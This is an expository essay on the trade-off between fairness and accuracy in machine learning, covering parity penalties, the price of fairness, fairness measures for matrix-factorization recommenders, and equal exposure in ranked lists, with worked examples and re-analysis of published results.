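The site might prefer to set a limit, such as a gap of at most 2 days, instead of choosing a value of $\lambda$. Every penalty weight corresponds to some limit. Let $w_\lambda$ be the model that minimises $L(w) + \lambda U(w)$, the error plus the weighted unfairness. A model with lower error and no more unfairness would have a lower total, which is impossible because $w_\lambda$ has the lowest total. So $w_\lambda$ is the most accurate model whose unfairness is at most $U(w_\lambda)$.

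The converse, that every limit has a matching weight, depends on convexity. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the result for convex losses and constraints. If the constrained solution has a Lagrange multiplier, then using this multiplier as the penalty weight recovers the solution. The multiplier is the rate at which the lowest attainable error falls as the limit loosens. In the example, take the limit $b^2 \le c$, with $c$ between 0 and 16. The best model uses the whole allowance, so $b = \sqrt{c}$ and

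$$\lambda = -\frac{d}{dc}\left[100 + \frac{(4-\sqrt{c})^2}{4}\right] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} - \frac{1}{4} .$$

For a limit of 2 days, $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, as in the table. Without convexity, the frontier can have sections that curve inward, which no penalty weight can reach. This matters for neural recommenders.

The multiplier grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero, the point of exact parity, so the squared penalty never fully closes the gap. A penalty on the absolute gap can close it. If the site adds $2|b|$ to the MSE instead of $\lambda b^2$, the total for any positive $b$ is $104 + b^2/4$, so it is lowest when the gap is zero. Any weight above 2 has the same effect.

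Even in a convex problem, $\lambda$ alone does not determine how large a gap remains. This is one of Ramirez and colleagues' main objections to fixed penalty weights, since the weight sets only how much unfairness counts relative to error. If only one loan in ten were for transport and nothing else changed, a weight of 0.25 would leave a gap of 1.06 days instead of 2, because changing the predictions for a small group adds little to the average error. A site that copied another site's $\lambda$ could therefore end up with a very different gap.

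### The price of fairness

Frontiers for different datasets are hard to compare because each has its own scale. Berk and colleagues therefore defined the price of fairness as a ratio. Let $w^*$ be the most accurate model without any fairness term, $\ell$ the prediction error and $f$ the fairness penalty. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PoF}(\alpha) = \frac{\min_w \ell(w) \ \text{ subject to } \ f(w) \le \alpha f(w^*)}{\ell(w^*)} .$$

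The price of fairness is 1 at $\alpha = 1$, and it rises or stays the same as $\alpha$ falls. Since $\alpha$ limits the penalty and the group penalty is a squared gap, halving the gap requires $\alpha = 1/4$. In the example, the price is 1.01 at $\alpha = 1/4$ and 1.04 at full parity.

This ratio depends on how well the model predicts without the parity penalty. If the site had better data on each loan and the error within sectors were 10 instead of 100, full parity would still add 4 to the MSE, but the ratio would be 1.4. A low ratio can therefore mean that the groups hardly differ or that the model is poor. A model that predicts no better than a constant has a ratio of 1 at every $\alpha$, because a constant already satisfies parity.

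del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, define the price as a difference instead, namely the lowest error with the fairness requirement minus the lowest error without it. By this definition full parity costs 4 squared days in both cases. The difference seems better for judging what one site gives up, while the ratio allows comparisons between outcomes with different units. Even then, Berk and colleagues warn, $\alpha$ is relative to each dataset's starting point. A dataset that begins with a huge gap can be less fair at $\alpha = 1/4$ than another is at $\alpha = 1$.

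### How the gap and the group sizes set the cost

A model with access to each loan's group closes the gap with the smallest increase in mean squared error (MSE) by shifting all of a group's predictions by the same amount. Let $p$ be the share of loans in the group with the higher average prediction, and let $\Delta$ be the gap. Assume that the model's errors average zero within each group. Shifting all predictions in one group by $s$ changes the squared error of a loan with error $e$ from $e^2$ to $e^2 + 2es + s^2$. The middle term averages to zero over the group, so the shift adds $s^2$ to the group's MSE.

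Let $s$ be the shift for the higher group and $t$ the shift for the other. Together they add $p s^2 + (1-p) t^2$ to the overall MSE, and closing the gap requires $t - s = \Delta$. The cheapest choice is $s = -(1-p)\Delta$ and $t = p\Delta$, which adds

$$p(1-p)^2\Delta^2 + (1-p)p^2\Delta^2 = p(1-p)\Delta^2 .$$

With equal groups and a gap of 4 days, this is $0.25 \times 16 = 4$. If the starting model is the best possible predictor, a correction that varies within a group cannot equalise the averages with less added squared error, because it has a larger average square for the same average shift.

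These shifts leave the overall average prediction unchanged because changing it would add error without improving parity. An identity in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* gives the added error as the squared change in the overall average plus $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the gap. Leaving a gap $b$ therefore adds $p(1-p)(\Delta - b)^2$ to the error.

Full parity raises the overall MSE most when the groups are equally large. If only one loan in ten is for transport, it adds 1.44. But the predictions for transport loans then move by 3.6 days, while those for shops move by 0.4. The MSE rises by about 13 for transport and by 0.16 for shops. A simulation in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* had a similar result with three groups, the smallest with a fifth of the people and the largest with half. When the gap was cut to half its original size, the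 smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's. A site that reports only its overall MSE would not show this difference between groups.

Parity of whole distributions loses at least as much accuracy as parity of averages. Del Barrio and colleagues express the exact loss in terms of the distance between the groups' distributions. For two groups, it is $p(1-p)$ times the average squared gap between predictions of the same rank. If transport loans are 4 days slower at every rank, the loss is 4 again. If they are 6 days slower in the slow half of each sector and 2 days slower in the fast half, the average gap is still 4 but the loss is 5. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, consider full parity too restrictive for numerical predictions and require it only at chosen quantiles or score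 thresholds. For example, a lending site might equalise across sectors only the share of loans it expects to fund within a week.

The formula changes if the model may not use the group label. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) examines this case. Suppose the site deletes the sector from its data, and the remaining features explain half of the variance in sector membership but are otherwise useless for predicting funding times. The best model then has an MSE of 102 and a gap of 2 days. A model that uses the label can reach the same gap with an MSE of 101. Closing the rest of the gap raises the MSE to 104 with or without the label. Deleting the label is therefore a poor way to reduce the gap in this example, though the law may still require it.

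We can check $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ against results from *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) for a dataset on crime in 1,994 US communities. Chzhen and colleagues split the communities by the percentage of Black residents into groups of 970 and 1,024, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives an added MSE of 0.012. When they corrected a random forest's predictions to give both groups nearly the same distribution, its test MSE rose from 0.020 to 0.033. For two less accurate models, it rose by only 0.010 and 0.008, perhaps because their original predictions did not reproduce the whole recorded gap between the groups, leaving a smaller gap to remove.

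### Six datasets

Berk and colleagues measured the trade-off on six datasets, none of them from a recommender. They used linear regression for crime rates and sentence lengths, and logistic regression for the four yes-or-no outcomes.

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Records | Smaller group | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 10,771 | Gender |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | 1,994 | 227 | Race |
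| COMPAS | Violent reoffending within two years | 3,373 | 1,455 | Race |
| Default | Credit card default | 30,000 | 11,888 | Gender |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | 12,079 | Gender |
| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | 5,969 | 385 | Gender |

They evaluated the models with the same ten-fold cross-validation that they used to choose $\gamma$. For the three largest datasets, they ran it on random samples of 30% to 50% of the records and repeated it with three different samples. For logistic regression, they computed the MSE of the predicted probabilities, so the price of fairness is a ratio of MSEs throughout.

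The random sample of cross pairs was very small on some datasets. For Communities and Crime, it had 454 of about 401,000 pairs, which may give only a rough estimate of the penalty.

The effect on accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On COMPAS and Sentencing, even strict limits on unfairness raised the error only mildly, while on Communities and Crime and on Law School, the error rose steadily as the limit tightened. With the individual penalty, the error on four datasets rose at a roughly constant rate as unfairness fell. On COMPAS and Default, the same penalty could reduce unfairness up to a point with almost no increase in error, but reducing it further raised the error sharply.

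On Communities and Crime and on Sentencing, the price of fairness rose similarly under all the penalties. On Default, it rose substantially under the group and hybrid penalties but was much more stable under the individual penalty. This is surprising because the group penalty is never larger than the individual penalty for the same model.

Berk and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting. The group penalty lets differences cancel, and training can find weights that make them cancel on the training data but not on new data. Cross-validation then selects a larger size penalty $\gamma$, which makes the model less accurate. The individual penalty allows no cancelling, so the model overfits less.

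Overfitting also helps explain why separate models for the two groups gained so little. In theory they should improve the trade-off, and they appeared to have a large effect on the training data, but on new data they sometimes made it worse. In Communities and Crime, a separate model for the smaller group has to learn 128 weights from about 204 communities. The price of fairness differed clearly between single and separate models in two cases. The single model's price was much higher on Law School under the group penalty, and much lower on Adult under the individual penalty.

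Berk and colleagues present their results as curves, without a table of errors and gaps, so readers can see the shape of each trade-off but not its exact size. All the models are linear or logistic, and they say that linear models perform poorly on some of the datasets. Fairness constraints add little error to a poor model, so a small increase in error on COMPAS or Sentencing might partly reflect weak predictions. The data are also old. Adult comes from the 1994 census, the bar exam study began in 1991, and the sentencing records describe inmates in 2010.

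Chzhen and colleagues later ran the method of Berk and colleagues on five datasets and measured unfairness by the largest difference between the groups in the share of predictions below any given value. On Communities and Crime, that difference fell from 0.55 to 0.16 while the test MSE rose from 0.033 to 0.037. On law school data, this time with grades as the outcome and race as the protected attribute, the difference fell from 0.15 to 0.10 while the MSE rose from 0.107 to 0.121. Across all five datasets, the MSE rose by between 8% and 24%. These percentages partly reflect how Chzhen and colleagues tuned the models. They chose the fairest settings among those with a validation error within 10% of the best, which rules out settings that are much fairer but much less accurate.

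For COMPAS, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that a fairness penalty with $\lambda = 0.3$ reduced the parity gap from 0.171 to 0.132. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%, well within the variation between runs. This fits the mild loss of accuracy that Berk and colleagues found, though the penalty removed less than a quarter of the gap.

A larger and more recent test in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* used 207,019 Californian records from 2018 to predict the logarithm of income, with white and non-white adults as the groups. The original model explained 58.2% of the variance. Aiming for full parity removed over 90% of the gap between the groups' predictions on test data and lowered the explained variance by 0.78 percentage points, a price of fairness of about 1.02. Up to a tenth of that loss may come from how the method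 converts predictions to ranks and back, rather than from parity itself. With half of the gap left, the model regained about 62% of the lost accuracy, less than the 75% the theory predicts.

### Training data and new data

A fairness constraint cannot improve accuracy on the training data. The unconstrained model has the lowest training error of all the available models. A constraint removes some of these models, and none of the rest can have a lower error. The price of fairness is therefore at least 1 when we compute both errors on the training data.

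On new data the unconstrained model no longer has this advantage, because it also fits noise in the training data. Suppose the site estimates each sector's average from $n$ past loans in that sector. The variance within each sector is 100, so each estimated average has a variance of $100/n$, and the expected MSE on new loans is $100 + 100/n$. A model that predicts the same number of days for everyone estimates a single average from all $2n$ loans. Its expected MSE is $100 + 50/n + 4$, where the 4 comes from ignoring the true gap.

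| Past loans per sector | Separate averages | Equal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 109 |
| 100 | 101 | 104.5 |

With 12 or fewer loans per sector, equal predictions are more accurate on new loans, even though the sectors differ by 4 days, because the constraint prevents overfitting as other restrictions do. With more data this benefit disappears, and the constraint raises the error by 4. A similar effect appeared in the Californian study's comparison of white, Black and Asian adults. Loosening the limit on unfairness always lowered the error that the method minimised, but did not always improve accuracy on the test data.

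Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and still violate it on new data. In the Californian study with three groups, the adjusted predictions had no gap on the data used to fit them, but almost 30% of the largest original gap remained on the test data.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse how far a model trained on limited data falls short of the frontier one could compute with unlimited data. They define fairness as a small difference between the groups' prediction errors, not between their average predictions. They study a single linear model that serves both groups. Even when its total loss is only slightly above the best possible, one group's error can be higher than intended and the other's lower. They recommend collecting similar amounts of data from each group when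 the groups differ strongly in how their features predict the outcome and the distribution of those features is unknown.

A system in use may be far from the frontier for simpler reasons, such as missing data or a crude method. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied property tax assessments in the United States using 26 million sales. Assessors often know little about individual homes, so their estimates tend towards the local average, which overtaxes cheap homes. Smith and colleagues trained models on past sales and tested them on the most recent year. Adding property features improved accuracy in most cases, and in more than 99% of those cases it also improved fairness.

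That result does not hold under demographic parity. Smith and colleagues call an assessment fair if the tax is proportional to a home's sale price, so a perfect predictor of sale price is also perfectly fair. Demographic parity requires equal average predictions across groups, but a perfect predictor reproduces the whole recorded gap between them, whether the gap comes from the loans themselves or from biased lenders. Better data might reduce the lending site's error within sectors from 100 to 60, but requiring equal average predictions would still add 4, so the price of fairness would rise from 1.04 to 1.07.

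## Parity penalties in rating prediction

The models so far predict from known features, such as a loan's size or sector. A site that predicts ratings often has few useful features and has to learn from the ratings themselves. Matrix factorization does this by giving each user and each item a short vector of numbers. The predicted rating of item $j$ by user $i$ is

$$\hat r_{ij} = p_i \cdot q_j + a_i + b_j ,$$

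where $p_i$ is the user's vector, $q_j$ the item's vector, $a_i$ how generously the user rates in general, and $b_j$ how well the item does in general. Suppose a user has the vector (1, 0.5) and a film has (0.6, −0.4). Their product is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With $a_i = 0.3$ and $b_j = 3.2$, the prediction is 3.9 stars. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. Training simply looks for values that fit the recorded ratings.

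Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, fit the model by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(i,j)\in X} (\hat r_{ij} - r_{ij})^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\sum_i \lVert p_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert q_j\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $X$ is the set of user-item pairs with a recorded rating. This objective is not convex, because the model multiplies two unknowns. Take one user, one film, vectors with a single entry and a recorded rating of 1, and leave out the other terms. The loss is $(pq-1)^2$. It is zero at $p=q=1$ and at $p=q=-1$, but halfway between them, at $p=q=0$, it is 1. A convex function could not rise above zero there.

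The equal-means penalty is also convex in the predictions but not in the user and item vectors. With one woman, one man and one film, the parity gap is $(p_1 - p_2)q$. The squared gap is zero when $p_1-p_2=2$ and $q=0$, and when $p_1-p_2=0$ and $q=2$, but it is 1 halfway between these points. The loss and the penalty are both convex in the user vectors if the item vectors are fixed, and in the item vectors if the user vectors are fixed, so an algorithm can alternate between optimizing the two sets. It may still stop at a local minimum, so the choice of search method can affect the error.

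### What equal averages leave unequal

Toshihiro Kamishima and co-workers had been adding such penalties to recommenders since 2012. They wanted predictions to be statistically independent of a chosen attribute, such as a user's gender or a film's age. Their first penalty used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group reveals about a prediction. According to Sakuma, one of the co-workers, they could not write down its derivative, and it could handle only very small datasets. They replaced it with mean matching, which is the squared parity gap, because averages were easy to compute.

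Equal averages leave other differences in place, as Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, in *Recommendation Independence*, point out. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, a survey that Kamishima co-wrote, describe two penalties that also respond to the spread of the predictions. Distribution matching uses the Bhattacharyya distance between the groups' distributions $f_0$ and $f_1$:

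$$-\ln \int \sqrt{f_0(y)\, f_1(y)}\; dy .$$

The integral is 1 if the distributions are identical and smaller if they overlap less. The other penalty is a more practical version of mutual information,

$$H(\hat Y) - \sum_s \Pr[S=s]\, H(\hat Y \mid S=s),$$

where $S$ is the group and $H$ is entropy. It treats the predictions as normally distributed, so that entropy depends only on the variance. The four borrowers from earlier show the difference. Shopkeepers and taxi drivers both had an average prediction of 0.1, with variances of 0.49 and 0.09. Mean matching gives a penalty of zero. If we fit normal curves to the two groups, the other penalties both come to 0.16.

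Normal curves still don't capture differences in the shape of the rating distributions. Suppose the model predicts 2 stars for half of the older films and 4 for the other half, and 1 star for a fifth of the newer films and 3.5 for the rest. Both groups average 3 stars with a variance of 1, so all three penalties are zero, even though every film at the top of the list is an older one.

The two penalties on spread are also not convex, even as functions of the predictions. If two people in a group swap predictions, the penalty does not change. Averaging the predictions before and after the swap gives both people the same prediction, so the group's spread is smaller and the penalty may be much higher.

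In the survey's example, a standard recommender predicted higher ratings for films released before 1990 than for later ones, and an independence penalty brought the two distributions much closer. Kamishima and co-workers also tried building independence into a probabilistic model of the ratings. This approach worked less well because the model makes randomly drawn ratings independent of the group, while the recommender shows users the expected rating.

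### Five measures of unfairness

Yao and Huang thought that equal averages were the wrong aim for most recommenders, and proposed four measures that compare predictions with recorded ratings. Their running example is a system that recommends $n$ courses to women and men. For course $j$, let $e_j$ be the women's average predicted rating minus their average recorded rating, and let $e'_j$ be the same difference for men.

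Value unfairness compares the errors with their signs:

$$U_{\text{val}} = \frac1n\sum_j \lvert e_j - e'_j\rvert .$$

If a course's predicted ratings are half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men, its value unfairness is 1.

Absolute unfairness ignores the direction of the errors:

$$U_{\text{abs}} = \frac1n\sum_j \big\lvert\, \lvert e_j\rvert - \lvert e'_j\rvert \,\big\rvert .$$

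The same course scores 0, because the system is equally wrong about both groups.

Underestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too low:

$$U_{\text{under}} = \frac1n\sum_j \big\lvert \max(0,-e_j) - \max(0,-e'_j)\big\rvert .$$

The course scores 0.5, all of it from the women's ratings. This measure suits cases where a missed recommendation does the most harm, such as when a strong student never hears of a subject she would excel in.

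Overestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too high:

$$U_{\text{over}} = \frac1n\sum_j \big\lvert \max(0,e_j) - \max(0,e'_j)\big\rvert .$$

The course again scores 0.5, this time because of the men, who may waste time looking into courses that don't suit them.

The fifth measure, non-parity, is the parity gap between women's and men's average predictions over all courses:

$$U_{\text{par}} = \lvert m_{\text{women}} - m_{\text{men}}\rvert .$$

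If predicted ratings average 3.4 for women and 3.6 for men, non-parity is 0.2, whether or not the predictions are right. A perfect predictor scores zero on the other four measures but can have non-parity of any size.

Under Yao and Huang's formulas, absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness, because the difference between the sizes of two errors is never larger than the difference between the signed errors. This contradicts their statement that absolute unfairness can be high while value unfairness is low. Both measures average the errors within each group before comparing the groups, so opposite errors cancel. If a course's predictions are two points too high for one woman and two points too low for another, those errors add nothing to the women's average error.

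Each measure can serve as a penalty. Yao and Huang smoothed the penalties by squaring differences smaller than 1 and gave them the same weight as the prediction error. For a parity gap below 1, this is the equal-means penalty with $\lambda = 1$. They tried no other weights, so their experiments give single points rather than a frontier.

### Simulated courses

Their first experiment used 400 simulated students and 300 simulated courses. Some courses tended to appeal to women, some to men, and some to students of either gender who enjoyed science and technology (STEM). A student liked a suitable course with probability 0.8 and any other with probability 0.2. Liking counted as +1 and disliking as −1, so every true expected rating was 0.6 or −0.6.

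Yao and Huang then skewed the data in two ways. First, four fifths of the women did not enjoy STEM, while four fifths of the men did. Second, students rated some kinds of course far more often than others. For example, women who did not enjoy STEM rated 60% of the courses that appealed to women and 10% of those that appealed to men. Although the simulated students always rated honestly, each kind of skew increased the prediction error and the first four measures of unfairness with ordinary matrix factorization, and both together increased them most.

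The table shows the results of adding each penalty under both kinds of skew. The error is the MSE on pairs without a recorded rating, measured against the true expected ratings, which are rarely available in real data.

| Penalty | Error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
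| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
| Parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

The value penalty cut the error by more than half. A likely reason is that it gives the smaller group more weight. If 100 men and 10 women have rated a course, minimizing the ordinary loss mostly fits the men's ratings, while the value penalty weights the two groups' average errors equally. The parity penalty does not use the recorded ratings, so it cannot correct errors in this way. It narrowed the parity gap by about a third, left the error roughly unchanged and made the other measures slightly worse.

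Most of the parity gap in this simulation exists because the simulated men like more of the courses. If the courses divide evenly among the three types, even a perfect predictor would have a gap of about 0.29 on the test pairs. The parity penalty pushed the gap below that figure.

The size of the value penalty's gain calls for some caution because the model without a penalty had learned very little. Its error was 0.317, while predicting 0 for every pair would give 0.36. Yao and Huang used vectors with two entries, which can reproduce the true ratings exactly, with one entry for gender and one for enjoying STEM, so a well-trained model should probably have done much better. They stopped training after 250 steps, and part of the gain may have come from the penalty speeding up training.

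### Film ratings

Yao and Huang also used MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5 stars. They chose five genres that men and women rate differently or with different frequency, and kept 2,953 users and 1,006 films. The parity penalty reduced the gap between women's and men's average predictions from 0.036 to 0.010 stars, while the error stayed at 0.887. The value penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, with an error of 0.886.

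The experiment could hardly have detected a loss of accuracy from parity, so the apparent absence of one is weak evidence that there is none. By the earlier formula $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, closing a gap of 0.036 adds at most 0.0003 to the MSE, while the reported uncertainty in the error was about 0.002.

A later test on MovieLens agrees closely with the formula. In *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the ratings into likes and dislikes and trained a matrix factorization model with a penalty on the absolute parity gap. The gap fell from 0.0225 to 0.0009, and the RMSE rose from 0.4147 to 0.4148. One gender supplied 24% of the ratings, so the formula predicts an RMSE increase of 0.0001.

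The gap was small from the start because the differences between women's and men's ratings nearly cancel across genres. Women gave musicals 3.79 stars on average and men 3.58, but both gave action films 3.45, and men rated crime and science fiction very slightly higher than women did. These differences barely show in an average over all films. Value unfairness, which compares the groups film by film, stayed at about 0.23 under the parity penalty.

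### When groups have different tastes

Yao and Huang object that parity makes sense only if preferences are unrelated to the attribute. They argue that gender, race and age do influence what people like, so forcing the groups' average predictions together may seriously damage the recommendations.

The damage from a parity penalty depends on whether the groups consist of users or items. In a matrix factorization model, each user has a number $a_i$ that raises or lowers all of that user's predictions equally. Changing these numbers can close the gap between women and men, and the size term in Yao and Huang's objective does not penalize the change. Every user would still see the same films in the same order. Parity of average predicted ratings between groups of users is therefore less harmful than the objection implies, but it may also achieve very little, unless the site shows the predicted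 ratings or recommends only items above a fixed score. Parity between groups of items can change the order. For example, raising the predictions for all transport loans moves them up every lender's list, including the lists of lenders who prefer shops.

The objection is stronger against stricter conditions. Suppose a system predicts 2 stars for STEM courses and 4 for arts courses when the student is a woman, and the reverse when the student is a man. Women and men both average 3 stars, and so do the two kinds of course, yet the system steers each gender towards a different subject. *Equal Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022) criticises earlier measures, including those of Kamishima and of Yao and Huang, for missing such cases. It proposes making predictions independent of the item's group within each group of users. That would stop the steering but also override any real difference in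 taste.

Whether a difference in taste should count depends partly on whether the ratings are reliable. Abdollahpouri and colleagues explain that independence is meant for feedback that may be unfair, for instance when employers rate minority applicants below their real ability. Measures that compare prediction errors assume the feedback is reliable. Yao and Huang make this assumption and admit it often fails, since a student's rating of a course also depends on whether the class was welcoming. A system that correctly predicts women's low ratings of an unwelcoming course has no value unfairness, and it will keep recommending the course to men.

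Sometimes the difference is real but the system should still ignore it. Abdollahpouri and colleagues mention laws and privacy policies that forbide using certain information, and online shops that sell their own goods alongside those of tenants, who are entitled to equal treatment. Users may also want the system to ignore a difference. Someone who already knows the popular films may want recommendations that ignore popularity, and someone looking for varied political conversation may want friend suggestions that ignore politics. A lower accuracy score against past behaviour is no loss to these users, because they asked for something different. For ordinary film recommendations, though, I see little in the reply that answers Yao and Huang's point that if women like musicals more, a good recommender should predict it.

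### Missing group labels

Applying a parity penalty requires data on each user's group, at least during training, and many users never disclose theirs. Shi and colleagues hid the gender of some users during training and compared several methods for handling the missing data. The table shows the remaining parity gap when the system had the gender of only 10% of users. Tenrec is a dataset of likes for videos on platforms run by the Chinese company Tencent.

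| Method | MovieLens gap | Tenrec gap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0225 | 0.0068 |
| Penalty on users with known gender | 0.0159 | 0.0053 |
| Penalty with guessed genders | 0.0095 | 0.0073 |
| Penalty on the worst case | 0.0034 | 0.0019 |
| Penalty with all genders known | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |

Guessing a user's gender from past behaviour helped on MovieLens but not on Tenrec, where the guesses were less accurate. Wrong guesses greatly weaken the correction because the model moves the mislabelled users in the wrong direction. If the groups are equally large and a share $\epsilon$ of each is mislabelled at random, the gap between the labelled groups is only $(1-2\epsilon)$ times the true gap. Shifting the labelled groups to close that gap moves the true groups together by only $(1-2\epsilon)$ times the shift. The correction therefore removes $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ of the true gap, so with 20%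 of labels wrong, 64% of the gap remains. When Shi and colleagues flipped labels at random, guessing was no better than using only the known labels once the error rate passed 20%.

Shi and colleagues' method allows for wrong guesses about gender. It first estimates the error rate of the guesses on users whose gender it knows. It then finds the reweighting of the data with the largest unfairness, among those that differ from the guessed groups by no more than this error rate, and adjusts the model to reduce that unfairness. Training alternates between these two steps. Shi and colleagues prove that the true groups lie within the range searched if the guesses have the right overall share of each gender. For users who refuse to let the system guess, the method assigns random labels and allows for any error.

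This protection reduces accuracy far more than parity itself does. On MovieLens with 10% of genders known, RMSE rose from 0.4147 to 0.4201. The corresponding increase in MSE is roughly 50 times the increase with full labels. Part of the difference arises because Shi and colleagues chose the settings that gave the fairest model with at least 98% of the original performance.

*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) also uses mutual information, but without recorded labels for the sensitive attribute. It splits each user's vector into two parts, one containing as much information about the attribute as possible and the other as little as possible, and uses the second for recommendations. It aims to remove all information about the group, which is much stricter than requiring equal averages across groups.

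### Millions of users

Fairness penalties also slow training. In Yao and Huang's simulation, the value penalty increased training time from 13 to 44 seconds, which matters little for 400 students but would matter for a large site. Large sites often use a form of matrix factorization that learns from clicks and alternates between updating user vectors and item vectors. While the item vectors are fixed, each user's vector comes from a separate small regression, so many computers can share the work.

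Togashi and Abe (2022), in *Fair Matrix Factorisation for Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, wanted to keep this advantage while spreading recommendations more evenly over individual items. With $m$ users, their penalty is

$$\frac12 \sum_j \Big(\frac1m \sum_i \hat r_{ij}\Big)^2 ,$$

which is large when some items have very high average predicted scores. Their model has no $a_i$ or $b_j$, so an item's average score is $q_j \cdot s$, where $s$ is the average of all the user vectors. This average ties the users together, because changing one user's vector changes the best vector for everyone else.

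Togashi and Abe avoid this problem by treating $s$ as a separate unknown and penalising any difference between it and the true average. The computers can then update all the items in parallel, take a step for all the users in parallel, apply one correction shared by all users that takes little computation, and update $s$. The objective is convex in each set of unknowns when the others are fixed. Togashi and Abe use this to prove that, if the vectors stay bounded, the method converges to a point where no small change improves the objective, though it need not be the best solution. Each round is faster than in the standard method, but the method needs more rounds and takes longer in total to reach good accuracy.

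With a large penalty weight, the NDCG of the top 100 items fell by about 11%, from 0.426 to 0.378, on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings, and by about 5%, from 0.297 to 0.283, on the Million Song Dataset, a collection of listening records. The recommendations covered more items, and the most heavily recommended items appeared less often. NDCG fell more for films than for songs, probably because popularity was more unequal in the film data to begin with. The film data had a Gini index of 0.90 and the song data 0.56, where 0 means that all items are equally popular and values near 1 mean that a few items receive nearly all the attention.

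## Equal exposure in ranked lists

Groups with equal average scores can still differ in visibility. If two shop loans score 10 and 0 and two transport loans both score 5, a list sorted by score puts a shop loan first. If the page has room for only one loan, lenders never see a transport loan.

Exposure measures an item's visibility directly, as the attention it can expect from its positions in the rankings shown. Researchers usually assume that attention depends only on position, and often give position $j$ the weight $v_j = 1/\log(1+j)$, the same discount as in DCG. With base-2 logarithms, the first four positions have weights 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. The shop loans, in first and fourth place, then have an average exposure of 0.72, about a quarter more than the transport loans' 0.57.

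No fixed order of these four loans gives the two sectors equal exposure. The sector with the top-ranked loan gets a total exposure of at least 1.43, which leaves at most 1.13 for the other. To equalise exposure, the site has to vary the order between viewers.

### From random rankings to a linear program

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, replace the single ranking with a probability for every possible ranking and find the best probabilities. Twenty items have more than two quintillion orders, too many for a computer to list. But expected exposure and expected DCG depend only on the chance $P_{ij}$ that item $i$ lands in position $j$, so 20 items require only 400 numbers.

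These chances form a doubly stochastic matrix, meaning that every row and every column sums to 1. Each row sums to 1 because the item must be somewhere, and each column does because each position holds exactly one item. The exposure of item $i$ is

$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P_{ij}\, v_j .$$

If $u$ is the list of the items' relevances and $v$ the list of position weights, the expected DCG is $u^\top P v$. The best ranking policy under demographic parity solves

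$$\max_P \; u^\top P v \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}, \quad \mathbf{1}^\top P = \mathbf{1}^\top, \quad 0 \le P_{ij} \le 1, \quad f^\top P v = 0 .$$

The entry $f_i$ is $1/n_0$ for each of the $n_0$ items in the first group and $-1/n_1$ for each of the $n_1$ items in the second, so $f^\top P v$ is the first group's average exposure minus the second's. The last constraint sets this parity gap to zero.

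This is a linear program because the objective and all the constraints are linear in $P$, so standard software can find its global optimum. Fixed rankings are separate points, and randomising makes the problem convex by also allowing the mixtures that lie on the straight line between any two of them.

The site still needs actual rankings to show. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of fixed rankings. To find these rankings, a program can pick any ranking that uses only non-zero entries of $P$, give it a weight equal to the smallest of those entries, subtract this weight from each entry used, and repeat with what is left. Every round reduces at least one entry to zero, so the process ends. A decomposition with at most $(N-1)^2+1$ rankings always exists. The site shows each ranking with a probability equal to its weight.

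### Six job applicants

Singh and Joachims illustrate the method with a website that ranks three men and three women for employers. Their published figures are inconsistent. The relevances run from 0.80 down to 0.75 in one place and from 0.81 to 0.76 in another, but the DCG they report for the ranking by relevance, 3.8193, matches relevances from 0.82 to 0.77 with natural logarithms. The calculations below use the values that match the reported DCG.

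| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Weight $1/\ln(1+j)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man 1 | 0.82 | 1.443 |
| 2 | Man 2 | 0.81 | 0.910 |
| 3 | Man 3 | 0.80 | 0.721 |
| 4 | Woman 1 | 0.79 | 0.621 |
| 5 | Woman 2 | 0.78 | 0.558 |
| 6 | Woman 3 | 0.77 | 0.514 |

The men's average exposure is 1.025 and the women's is 0.564. The women therefore get 45% less exposure, not 30% less as Singh and Joachims state. This percentage is the same for any base of logarithm. The corrected figure strengthens their point, since the average difference in relevance is only 0.03.

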